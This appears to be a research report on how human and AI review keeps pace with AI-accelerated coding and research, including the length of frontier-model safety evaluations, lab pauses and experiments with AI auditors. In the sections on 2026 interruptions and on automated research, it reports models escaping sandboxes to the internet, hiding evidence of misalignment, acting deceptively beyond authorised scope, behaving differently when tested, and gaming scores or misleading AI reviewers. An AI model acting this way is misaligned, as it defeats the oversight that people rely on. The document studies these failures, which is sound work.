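Human effort in this model includes review, design, coordination and deciding what to release. Review by colleagues appears to explain only part of the gap. Agents that work alongside the developer raised the number of lines written by 741%, but the number of pull requests by only 65%. A *pull request* is a set of changes that a developer submits for merging. Colleagues normally review the code after that, so much of the gain had disappeared before they would have seen it. The developer's own checking of the agent's work and unnecessarily long code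 may each account for some of that loss.

The gains shrank further by the release stage, where the same agents raised the number of releases by only 20%. A queue for review could cause this, but teams might also put more changes into each release or write code for experiments that they never meant to release. Counts of finished items cannot separate these explanations because they do not show how long each item waited or who it was waiting for. The elasticity of 0.25 cannot separate them either, because Demirer and colleagues chose it to fit the same pattern of shrinking gains.

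In their data from four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, though by very different amounts in each marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Review cannot have been the limit there, because these apps had already reached the public. The apps may have been poor, or users may have been slow to find them.

At the company He and colleagues studied, review did not stop most of the extra code from merging. The share of submitted changes that merged fell only from 91% to 85% while volume tripled. If reviewers elsewhere behave similarly, much of the gap between code written and code released must have other causes. Public GitHub projects are also very different from that company, since many have only one developer and no one else to review the code.

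### Why review might thin

Records of code changes show that review thinned at one company, but not why individual reviewers did less. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked for possible reasons in what software developers write about their work. They collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads and had a language model label the claims in a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. They then used these labels to build, by hand, a theory of 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

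Developers suggest several ways AI could weaken review. They often complain that agents write code faster than people can review it. Some also say that AI moves them from writing code to reviewing it, which many enjoy less, and that this could lead to boredom and burnout. Others worry that people who no longer write the code will stop understanding it. That could start a vicious circle, because poor understanding makes the next review harder and a shallow review adds little understanding.

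Other developers argue that AI reviewers, or agents that check their own work, can replace human reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues theorise that AI's effect on software quality depends on how a team organises review and how much expertise its members bring to it. The company with the doubling target fits this account, since it rewarded merges and approved many changes automatically.

These are hypotheses, and the number of people who voice one does not indicate how often it is true. Early adopters and sellers of AI tools write a disproportionate share of such material, and AI may have written some of it. Agarwal and colleagues present their theory for others to test.

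They also examined public GitHub projects and found the opposite trend to the company's. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent-written changes had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for human-written changes, about 14%. People in these projects seem to have trusted agents at first, then started to check their work much as they check each other's.

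However, much of this checking was not independent. For 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent for it, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The same question would apply to a frontier AI company's figures, since a researcher who directs an agent is usually the first person to check its results.

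Review can therefore recover as well as decline. Incentives may explain the difference, because maintainers of a public project often receive code from strangers and seldom have a manager who counts merges. No study has yet tested this by comparing the two settings.

### Research results waiting for a reader

Scientific results take longer to check than most code changes, so a backlog can build up faster. Gusev and Bernal Neira ran swarms of AI agents at Purdue University that produced enough material for 45 potential papers and 8 programmes of laboratory experiments in a few weeks. In one run, the agents wrote more notes within a day than the two researchers could read in a week. Most of the calendar time was spent waiting for limits on the researchers' AI subscriptions to reset, so the backlog would have grown faster with a larger budget.

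They estimate that a full review would take months, assuming three working days for each of the 53 items, or about 160 working days for one person. Nobody has timed the review, and they consider three days short for a careful check of a full paper.

If the agents took four weeks and could not continue until one person had reviewed everything, review would take 32 of the 36 weeks, or 89% of the cycle. With eight equally qualified reviewers, it would take half the cycle. Gusev and Bernal Neira put the cost of the computing behind the results at more than $15,000 at pay-per-use prices. If a reviewer costs $500 a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, the review costs $80,000, more than five times as much as the computing.

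In practice, the agents did continue, and other agents checked their work. In one case, the agents built a system to produce bounds for 289 optimisation problems, along with proofs that a separate program could check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 problems. A later audit, also by an agent, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. On a recheck, 188 of the 269 bounds passed. The proofs of the other 81 were invalid, though none of those bounds turned out to be false. A new run then certified 203 bounds. An agent caught the error before any person had looked, but until then anyone relying on the first automated check would have accepted 81 unproven results.

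Human review has also declined in other automated research. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe ScientistTwo, a system that generated 86 papers. Its builders relied mainly on AI reviewers, and people read only 33 of the papers.

A survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain suggests a milder burden in ordinary research. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT's FutureTech research group published it in September 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The other 54% spend a quarter or less, so a scientist in that group who saves eight hours a week still gains at least six.

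The survey result rests on scientists' own estimates, and it gives checking time as a share of the time saved, not of a whole project. The scientists mostly direct AI themselves and can stop when they have more results than they can handle, whereas the Purdue agents had instructions to keep going. That alone could explain much of the difference between a modest burden and a backlog of months. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers and treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as a new bottleneck in science, which suggests that they expect the burden to grow.

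### How closely these settings resemble frontier AI research

The software company is a good guide to routine code review in AI development because, like a frontier developer, it had skilled engineers, generous access to AI and strong pressure to produce more. A frontier developer probably faces a heavier review load. Lines changed per developer grew about 2.4 times at this company, while Anthropic reports an eightfold rise in merged code per engineer. If a 2.4-fold increase halved the share of changes with a human comment, an eightfold increase could reduce human review much further unless the developer deliberately protects it.

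On the other hand, Anthropic and OpenAI can build automated reviewers around their best models, and may take more care with code that affects a training run than a company takes with a customer-support feature. The company's records also end in April 2026, and newer models may make fewer mistakes, or ones that are harder to spot.

The Purdue experiment is a weaker guide to review in AI research. Its agents worked mostly on theory, which needs little more than a computer and a subscription. AI research depends on experiments that need scarce chips, so the number of results cannot grow as freely as the number of draft proofs. Many of those experiments also produce a score, which makes a first check quick. A developer can review only the few results it plans to use in the next model, though a wrong result among them would do more harm than an unread paper about optimisation.

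None of these studies covers anything like the decision to let a new model start work. When the software company had too many changes to review, it could approve the less important ones with an automated check, knowing that it could undo most of them later. A developer approving a single new model doesn't have a set of less important cases to handle this way. It can shorten the decision only by gathering evidence faster, requiring less of it, or letting the model start work before it has the evidence.

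## How long safety evaluations and pauses have taken

The publicly known periods for checking frontier models range from 24 hours to six months. Some are the time an outside tester had access to a model, and others are the time a developer held a model back.

### Documented evaluation periods

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that evaluators had six months to test GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but sometimes had less than a week two years later. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) notes that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough testing with fewer resources. When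 the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, OpenAI referred it to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

Going from six months to one week cuts testing time by 96%. OpenAI seems to have kept testing from delaying releases partly by doing less of it, much as the software company did with code review. However, the evidence comes from anonymous sources, and the newer models may have needed fewer new tests than GPT-4 did.

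Outside evaluators have since had somewhat longer. METR received access to GPT-5 four weeks before OpenAI released it in August 2025. In that time METR assessed only some of the risks, leaving out the model's alignment, persuasive abilities and potential for misuse. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to work inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each researcher spent those 16 working days on the company's monitoring system rather than on a particular model.

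| Date | Subject | Period | What the period measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2023 | GPT-4 | Six months | Safety testing before release | City AM |
| Reported April 2025 | Newer OpenAI models | Days, sometimes under a week | Time that testers had | City AM |
| July–August 2025 | GPT-5 | Four weeks | METR's access before release | METR |
| February 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 24 hours | Block on internal use | Anthropic |
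| 21 July–11 August 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring system | Three weeks | Access for two outside researchers | CNA |
| 7 August–1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 25 days | Time from the warning about its hacking abilities to the decision that its safeguards were sufficient | OpenAI |

The Astra figure includes the time spent building safeguards but leaves out some testing, because OpenAI already had preliminary results by 7 August. The UK AI Security Institute also tests frontier models before release, but does not appear to publish how long it has each model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations by date but does not give their durations. The gap between a listed date and the model's release does not show how long the evaluation took, since METR's entry for Claude 3.7 is dated 4 April 2025, more than a month after Anthropic released the model.

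### Evaluation time and release intervals

Dividing each of these periods by the time since the previous release gives a review share, but GPT-5's share depends on which model counts as the previous one. METR's four weeks are about 3% of the time since GPT-4, 17% of the time since GPT-4.5 and 25% of the time since o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

The ratio of testing time to the interval between releases can exceed 100%, as it did for GPT-4. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three and a half months before GPT-4, and the six months of testing for GPT-4 equaled more than 170% of that interval. Testing of one model can clearly overlap with the release of another, and these figures do not show which part of the testing delayed anything.

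The interval between releases also differs from the cycle time, since a model can start helping with research long before customers get it. Because neither the review time nor the cycle time is known, these cases cannot show whether review's share of the cycle has grown.

Release dates can show how much a fixed testing period would matter at the current pace. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and announced GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on 17 November, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Four weeks of outside testing would take up 37% of that time. A developer could avoid most of the delay by testing an early version while the final one finished training, at the risk of missing faults that appear late in training.

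### Running a test and building one

Evaluators have to build a test and then run it on each new model. They can build the test before the model exists, which avoids delay, but if the existing tests stop working, the model may have to wait for new ones.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a second test from 20 newer serious flaws, made public between June and August 2026. It published the results on 1 September, so it spent at most about a month on the newest flaws. Later models may have learned about these flaws in training too, so OpenAI may have to spend time building a new test for each generation.

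A test can also become too easy. A model's *time horizon*, as METR defines it, is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Placing a task on this scale therefore requires knowing how long people take to do it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. METR had to estimate the rest, and any error in those estimates carries over into the time horizon. If tasks labelled as 16 hours really take people eight, a model that completes half of them has a time horizon of eight hours, not 16.

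By May 2026, an early version of Mythos Preview had reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. METR cannot use those tasks to tell whether a model above that level can do two days of human work or two weeks of it. A developer that wants to know must wait for longer tasks or base its decision on other evidence.

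Longer tasks take much more work to prepare. Suppose evaluators want three people to complete each of 30 tasks. If each task takes eight hours, this requires 720 hours of skilled work, but if each takes 160 hours, about a working month, it requires 14,400 hours, or roughly seven years of one person's time. Even with unlimited staff, the measurements would take a month, because each person would need that long to finish one task.

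Evaluators could do this work in advance if they knew when they would need it. Anthropic estimates that the horizon doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 16 hours to 160 in a little over 13 months. Evaluators who waited until models reached the limit of one set of tasks before preparing the next would always be behind.

Running the tests also takes longer. An AI system may do a month of human work in far less than a month, but evaluators rarely learn enough from one attempt. They read the failures, fix a broken tool or an unclear instruction, and try again, since otherwise they might mistake a fault in the test for a limit of the model. If each round needs m days for the model to run and h days for people to study the result, then r rounds take

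r × (m + h) days.

A hypothetical evaluation with five rounds takes less than three days if each round has an hour-long run and half a day of reading. It takes 25 days if each round has a three-day run and two days of reading. If a trusted AI checker did all the reading instantly, the longer evaluation would still take 15 days.

More time may not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that preceded Astra, it saw substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR wrote that it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this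 out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The summer pilot at OpenAI gave METR and Redwood access of that kind, but they assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. Their public summary appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. Reviews done at human speed on fast-changing systems can easily produce findings about a version that no longer exists.

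### Interruptions in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for safety reasons in the second half of 2026. These cases became public because something had gone wrong or a well-known model was late. They don't show how long a typical check takes, because an approval that took one afternoon would not have made the news and because much of the time in these cases went into repairs.

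OpenAI slowed down over the summer because of the Hugging Face incident in July and early evidence of Astra's hacking abilities. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly. The two-week pause in reinforcement learning also followed the incident. OpenAI gave no starting date for the longer hold on its largest planned run, but that run was already waiting on 18 August and restarted on 28 August, so the hold lasted at least ten days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company had also promised to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

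Smaller training runs and evaluations continued throughout, as did other research and product work, according to Fortune (2026). When OpenAI moved its Astra work to more secure systems, safety and alignment research went first. Some small experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the cost of delayed research.

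A faster reviewer would have saved OpenAI only part of this time, because its engineers also had to isolate workloads from the internet, remove vulnerable shared services and extend the monitoring. AI systems might speed up that engineering, but with instant verdicts from an AI checker, OpenAI would mostly have learned sooner that its systems were not ready.

The September pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

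AI agents did much of the checking during those 11 days. OpenAI had teams of them try to break out of its research environments, and they reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes one flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. OpenAI then repaired the faults and concluded that no route to the internet was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors, though this is its assessment of its own defences. The case suggests that AI systems can speed up the search for faults, but every fault they find adds repair work before training can resume. OpenAI's account does not separate the time spent searching from the time spent on repairs.

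In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the model did not meet the company's safety standards. According to Mint, OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what kind of work it had done. The release had been planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Customers instead received GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 17 to 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended October date. Development evidently continued, since a newer version was ready within two months.

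Weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model, largely because it respected limits on what it was allowed to do. In simulated tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Astra then fell short on staying within its authorised scope. Developers therefore cannot assume that a new model keeps its predecessor's good traits, and have to repeat the checks even for what looks like a minor update.

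Axios reported that Anthropic had argued in mid-August that its planned safeguards made a pause unnecessary, but the company soon stopped some work too. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Lower-risk training apparently continued. In July, Anadolu Agency had reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that Claude models had broken into real organisations because of misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic has also built a system that blocks attempts to escape or exploit a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person (Fortune, 2026).

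Anthropic's halt and OpenAI's September pause both covered evaluations, because a test of hacking skills can do damage. While such tests are paused, the developer gathers less evidence about its newest models. It may have to gather the missing evidence before it can approve them, which extends the delay past the formal end of the pause.

By November, the interruptions had led to lasting rules at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before release. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access. It had already proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers document a run's safety before continuing it. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases but does not say by how many days.

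### Minimum evaluation times

Each company decided on these pauses alone, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down together. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to setting an agreed minimum testing time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers who sign the code to give evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Systemic risks include large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

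Signing the code is voluntary. The code offers developers one way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and its drafters expected those duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. A company that signs can still argue for a shorter period, because the binding requirement is adequate time and the 20 days are an example. The period covers building tests as well as running them, so a team that needs new tests could spend most of it building them.

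Outside evaluators must also get adequate time. A developer may do without them only if it searches early and cannot find anyone qualified, or if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed. The second exception requires the new model to score no higher than the old one on relevant tests, apart from negligible or harmless differences, so a developer could rarely use it for a much more capable model.

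The code requires the full assessment before a model goes on the market. During development, signatories can rely on lighter tests, such as automated ones, at stages they choose, unless the results show that more testing is needed. A model could therefore help build its successor for months before the 20-day standard applied. A developer acting in good faith can also deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release if it supplies an interim one.

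If all 20 business days were on the critical path, those four weeks would make up 16% of a 180-day cycle, 47% of a 60-day cycle and 93% of a 30-day cycle. Because the figure is only an example, developers could argue for less time once AI systems did more of the testing. A strict legal minimum would remove that flexibility, but it would also stop developers from cutting the time under competitive pressure.

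The United States has no binding minimum time for safety testing. An executive order created a voluntary 30-day window in which national security agencies can examine the models most capable of hacking, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The order gave the government no power to approve or block a release. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a voluntary testing framework in August. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* lists four commitments in the accord that leading AI companies made with the White House in September: internal controls, a team to carry them out, an outside auditor and a supervisory board committee. None of the four sets a minimum time for testing.

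Governments can still cause delay by testing models in sequence. The Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from Britain's AI Security Institute until US authorities considered them secure, then reversed this policy in October, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. If each government needed four weeks, testing one after the other would take eight weeks instead of four.

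## Experiments on AI systems as checkers

An AI checker saves people time only if they can act on its verdicts without repeating its work. That depends on how often it makes two kinds of error. A *miss* is a fault the checker fails to report, and a *false alarm* is a report of a fault that doesn't exist. To count either kind, experimenters need another source for the right answer, such as a later outage caused by a bug.

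### Bugs in code

Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on bugs that had caused past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot service. It found that running the reviewer on every code change would have caught roughly a third of these bugs before they reached users. All of these bugs had got past the engineers who wrote the code and whatever checks Anthropic had at the time, so the result shows what AI review would have added. The reviewer may catch a larger share of ordinary bugs, which people catch too. The test did not include bugs that never caused an incident.

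Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate or cost, so the test doesn't show how much work people would have left. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 changes contain a serious bug, and that the AI reviewer flags 33 of them. If it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, people would receive 528 warnings, of which 6% are real. At 15 minutes per change, they would need 132 hours to check only the flagged changes, compared with 2,500 to check all of them, but they would miss 67 bugs. If they read every change and used the warnings as well, they would catch more bugs but save no time. A reviewer that catches a third of the bugs people missed is therefore useful as an additional check, but that alone doesn't justify handing review over to it.

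*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (2025) tested language models under controlled conditions by giving them blocks of code and asking them to judge whether each was correct and to suggest improvements. The models made too many mistakes to review code without people, but they consistently did better with a description of the problem the code was meant to solve. Newer models have probably made the first result out of date. They may still benefit from a description, which somebody has to write, because no reviewer can tell a bug from a deliberate choice without knowing what the author intended.

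False alarms are harder to count in a working company. At the company studied in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8% of the automated reviewer's comments as resolved. The unresolved comments may include valid ones that busy developers ignored. Some resolved comments may also have been false alarms, because making a pointless change can take less time than arguing. A record of comments cannot show missed bugs, because they produce no comment.

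### Criticism of scientific papers

Errors in research are rarely as visible as a website failure, so experiments on AI checkers usually need experts to supply the right answers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists to judge reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some from the journals' reviewers and some from three AI models. They judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The AI reviewers could read the paper, its supplementary files and its code, and could search the web except for the publisher's site.

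| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, significant and well-supported criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer rated best on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Human reviewer rated worst on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

Counting unclear criticisms as incorrect, 13.8% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were false alarms, compared with 7.7% for the best human reviewer. But more of its criticisms were useful. In the last column, the other two models' leads over the best human reviewer were too small to rule out chance. AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while people had no limit. The limit may have helped the AI reviewers by making them leave out weak points.

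The scientists traced wrong AI criticisms to several typical causes: the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's customs, lost track of material spread across long papers and supplements, or exaggerated minor problems. When two scientists rated the same paper, they agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time but about significance only 59.9% of the time.

Rating a criticism took about seven minutes on average. Three AI reviews of one paper contain about 13 criticisms, so checking them all would take an expert about an hour and a half. That may be less time than writing a careful review takes, but the total time still grows with the number of papers.

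### Panels of AI reviewers

Kim and colleagues measured how much reviewers overlap, because nobody has a complete list of the faults in these papers that would let them count misses directly. They paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper, then counted the pairs that made the same point about the same part of the paper. These made up 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers, 3.4% of pairs from two people, and 5.1% of pairs from a person and an AI. There were more than 65,000 pairs, so an AI model, GPT-5.4, judged most of them. It agreed with people on 92.7% of a test set, and the overlap percentages include a correction for its errors.

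Part of the sixfold difference arises because AI reviews were shorter, with about four criticisms on average compared with about nine in human reviews. If two four-point reviews share three points, 3 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 19%. If two nine-point reviews share three points, 3 of 81 pairs match, or 4%. The reported rates are therefore roughly what we would expect if two AI reviewers shared three quarters of their points and two human reviewers shared a third, which is still a large difference but closer to twofold than sixfold.

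One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points that human reviewers had made, and all three together raised 46.3%. If each reviewer had raised 26.9% and their misses had been independent, three would have raised 61% and two would have raised 47%. The three therefore covered about as much as two independent reviewers would, which fits the earlier arithmetic of correlated misses. Some of the shortfall may instead arise because certain points are hard for anyone but the original reviewer to think of.

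These three models came from different companies. Checkers from a single lineage may overlap even more, so a developer whose only trusted checkers are its own earlier models could gain less from adding a second or third.

A panel of both people and AI reviewers looks more promising. An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of the points a human reviewer made, about the same as the 25.8% raised by a second person. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no match in any human review, and 81.8% of those were correct. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers can complement people but should not replace them. They tested models from late 2025, but newer models also had much room for improvement. Of the three later models they report results for, Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 50.5% on an automated version of the test.

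### Agents that look for planted faults

Researchers can test an auditor by training a fault into a model and checking whether the auditor finds it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version invents citations about AI safety, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy. Extra training made the models less likely to disclose their hidden behaviours. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each version and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. Another AI model judged whether any guess matched the planted behaviour.

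The agent found the fault in 35.5% of audits with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant.

Success depended heavily on how the fault got into the model. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest versions, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest versions, which had learned from conversations demonstrating the behaviour and had stronger training against confession. On these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Accidental faults usually come without a document describing them, so the lower figure may be the better guide. But Sheshadri and colleagues say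 nobody knows which versions best resemble future frontier models.

An audit counts as successful even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong, so the success rate leaves out a large number of false alarms. Repeating audits adds more. In one group of models, the agent with ordinary chat found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts. At that rate, a developer would need 47 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one correct guess, and somebody would have to investigate up to 470 guesses. With either of the two best tools for this fault, the agent found it in 15 of 16 attempts, but a developer that doesn't already know the fault cannot know which tool to choose.

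Some tools made the agent worse. One altered the audited model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the model often reported faults it didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. Another gave the agent findings from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing program. The findings helped the agent recognise models that defer to users who are wrong, but it found concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits, down from 60. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model fewer questions of their own, and many of those questions followed up on possible problems Petri had flagged.

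Sheshadri and colleagues mention a similar earlier exercise in which three of four human teams found a hidden objective. People cannot repeat such a test once they know the answer, but an AI agent can start again with no memory of it. This makes AI auditors much easier to compare and improve.

Even when a fault is planted in a model, the model may not reliably show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only 7 passed. An auditor that finds nothing wrong with one of the other six may be right, but the experiment would record a miss. This problem may affect the main AuditBench results less, because they come from the larger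 Llama models, which did show their planted behaviours more strongly than the original model.

### Automated repair of known failures

After finding a fault, a developer has to repair it and check the repair. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents had reduced all ten of the failures they worked on, including deception, power seeking and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on small open models and sharing the results.

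People had chosen all ten failures in advance, and each already had public tests. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five tests per failure, without seeing the test questions. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the gains, which gives little credit for improving only some of the tests. For example, closing 81%, 81% and 1% of the gap to a perfect score on three tests gives an ordinary average of 54% but a geometric mean of 19%. The researchers rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

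The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for giving in to users, and 96%, for exploiting flaws in how a task measures success. The agents therefore mitigated all ten failures, as the study claims, but didn't eliminate them. For every failure, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents didn't know about. Petri's conversations with the models, which lasted up to five turns, showed improvements in almost every comparison. The study measured success with automated tests that people had selected and validated, some of which used AI models as graders.

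The agents' ideas also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. At the reported $4 per agent-hour, running five agents for that long would cost about $128, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Neither figure includes the computing used for training. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 attempts, so it may be partly luck.

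AI systems also checked whether the agents had cheated. They flagged 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, it had built training data that copied a test's format, or had tried to mislead the AI reviewer that approved its code. The study does not measure how much cheating went undetected. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the flagged cases, so a blind spot in that model could have affected all three steps.

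One part of the study comes close to a careful lineage. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. But Petri provided both the score Sonnet 5 was trying to raise and the score used to measure its success. The result therefore shows that a model can quickly improve a successor's score on a chosen audit, but not whether the successor is safer in situations the audit doesn't cover.

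### Research with a score and research without one

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on supervising a strong model with a weaker one. Agents closed 97% of the performance gap, and two people closed 23%. This kind of score can mislead. If the weak supervisor scores 60% and training on correct answers gives 80%, a method that closes 23% of the gap scores 64.6%, and one that closes 97% scores 79.4%.

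The two researchers spent their seven days adjusting four existing methods. The nine agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, took five days and cost about $18,000. People chose the problem, wrote the scoring rules and kept the correct answers out of the agents' reach.

The agents still found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. The scoring system accepted unlimited submissions, so an agent could change its answer to one test question and learn the correct answer by seeing whether the score rose. In a mathematics task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right. In a coding task, they ran the code to see whether it worked. Wen and colleagues predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. People had to notice that a high score no longer measured what they had intended.

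Wen and colleagues used the main task, judging which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, because it was the hardest to exploit. The most successful method found there also worked in mathematics and coding, while a second worked only in mathematics. They then tried one of the leading methods, which had recovered 78% of the gap, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The method might still work at scale, since this was a single attempt and they suspect that they had not drawn enough information out of the larger model. But the attempt shows that a developer has to repeat the check at full scale before relying on a result from a smaller experiment.

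Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to devise them themselves. But they expect future agents to produce ideas that are much harder to verify.

Agents have done much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then judged the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

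The agents handled all the engineering, but drew broad conclusions from small or artificial datasets and gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems. Two questions are a very small sample, and the judges had already chosen their own approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. But they also knew the questions well enough to notice faults that a hurried reviewer might miss.

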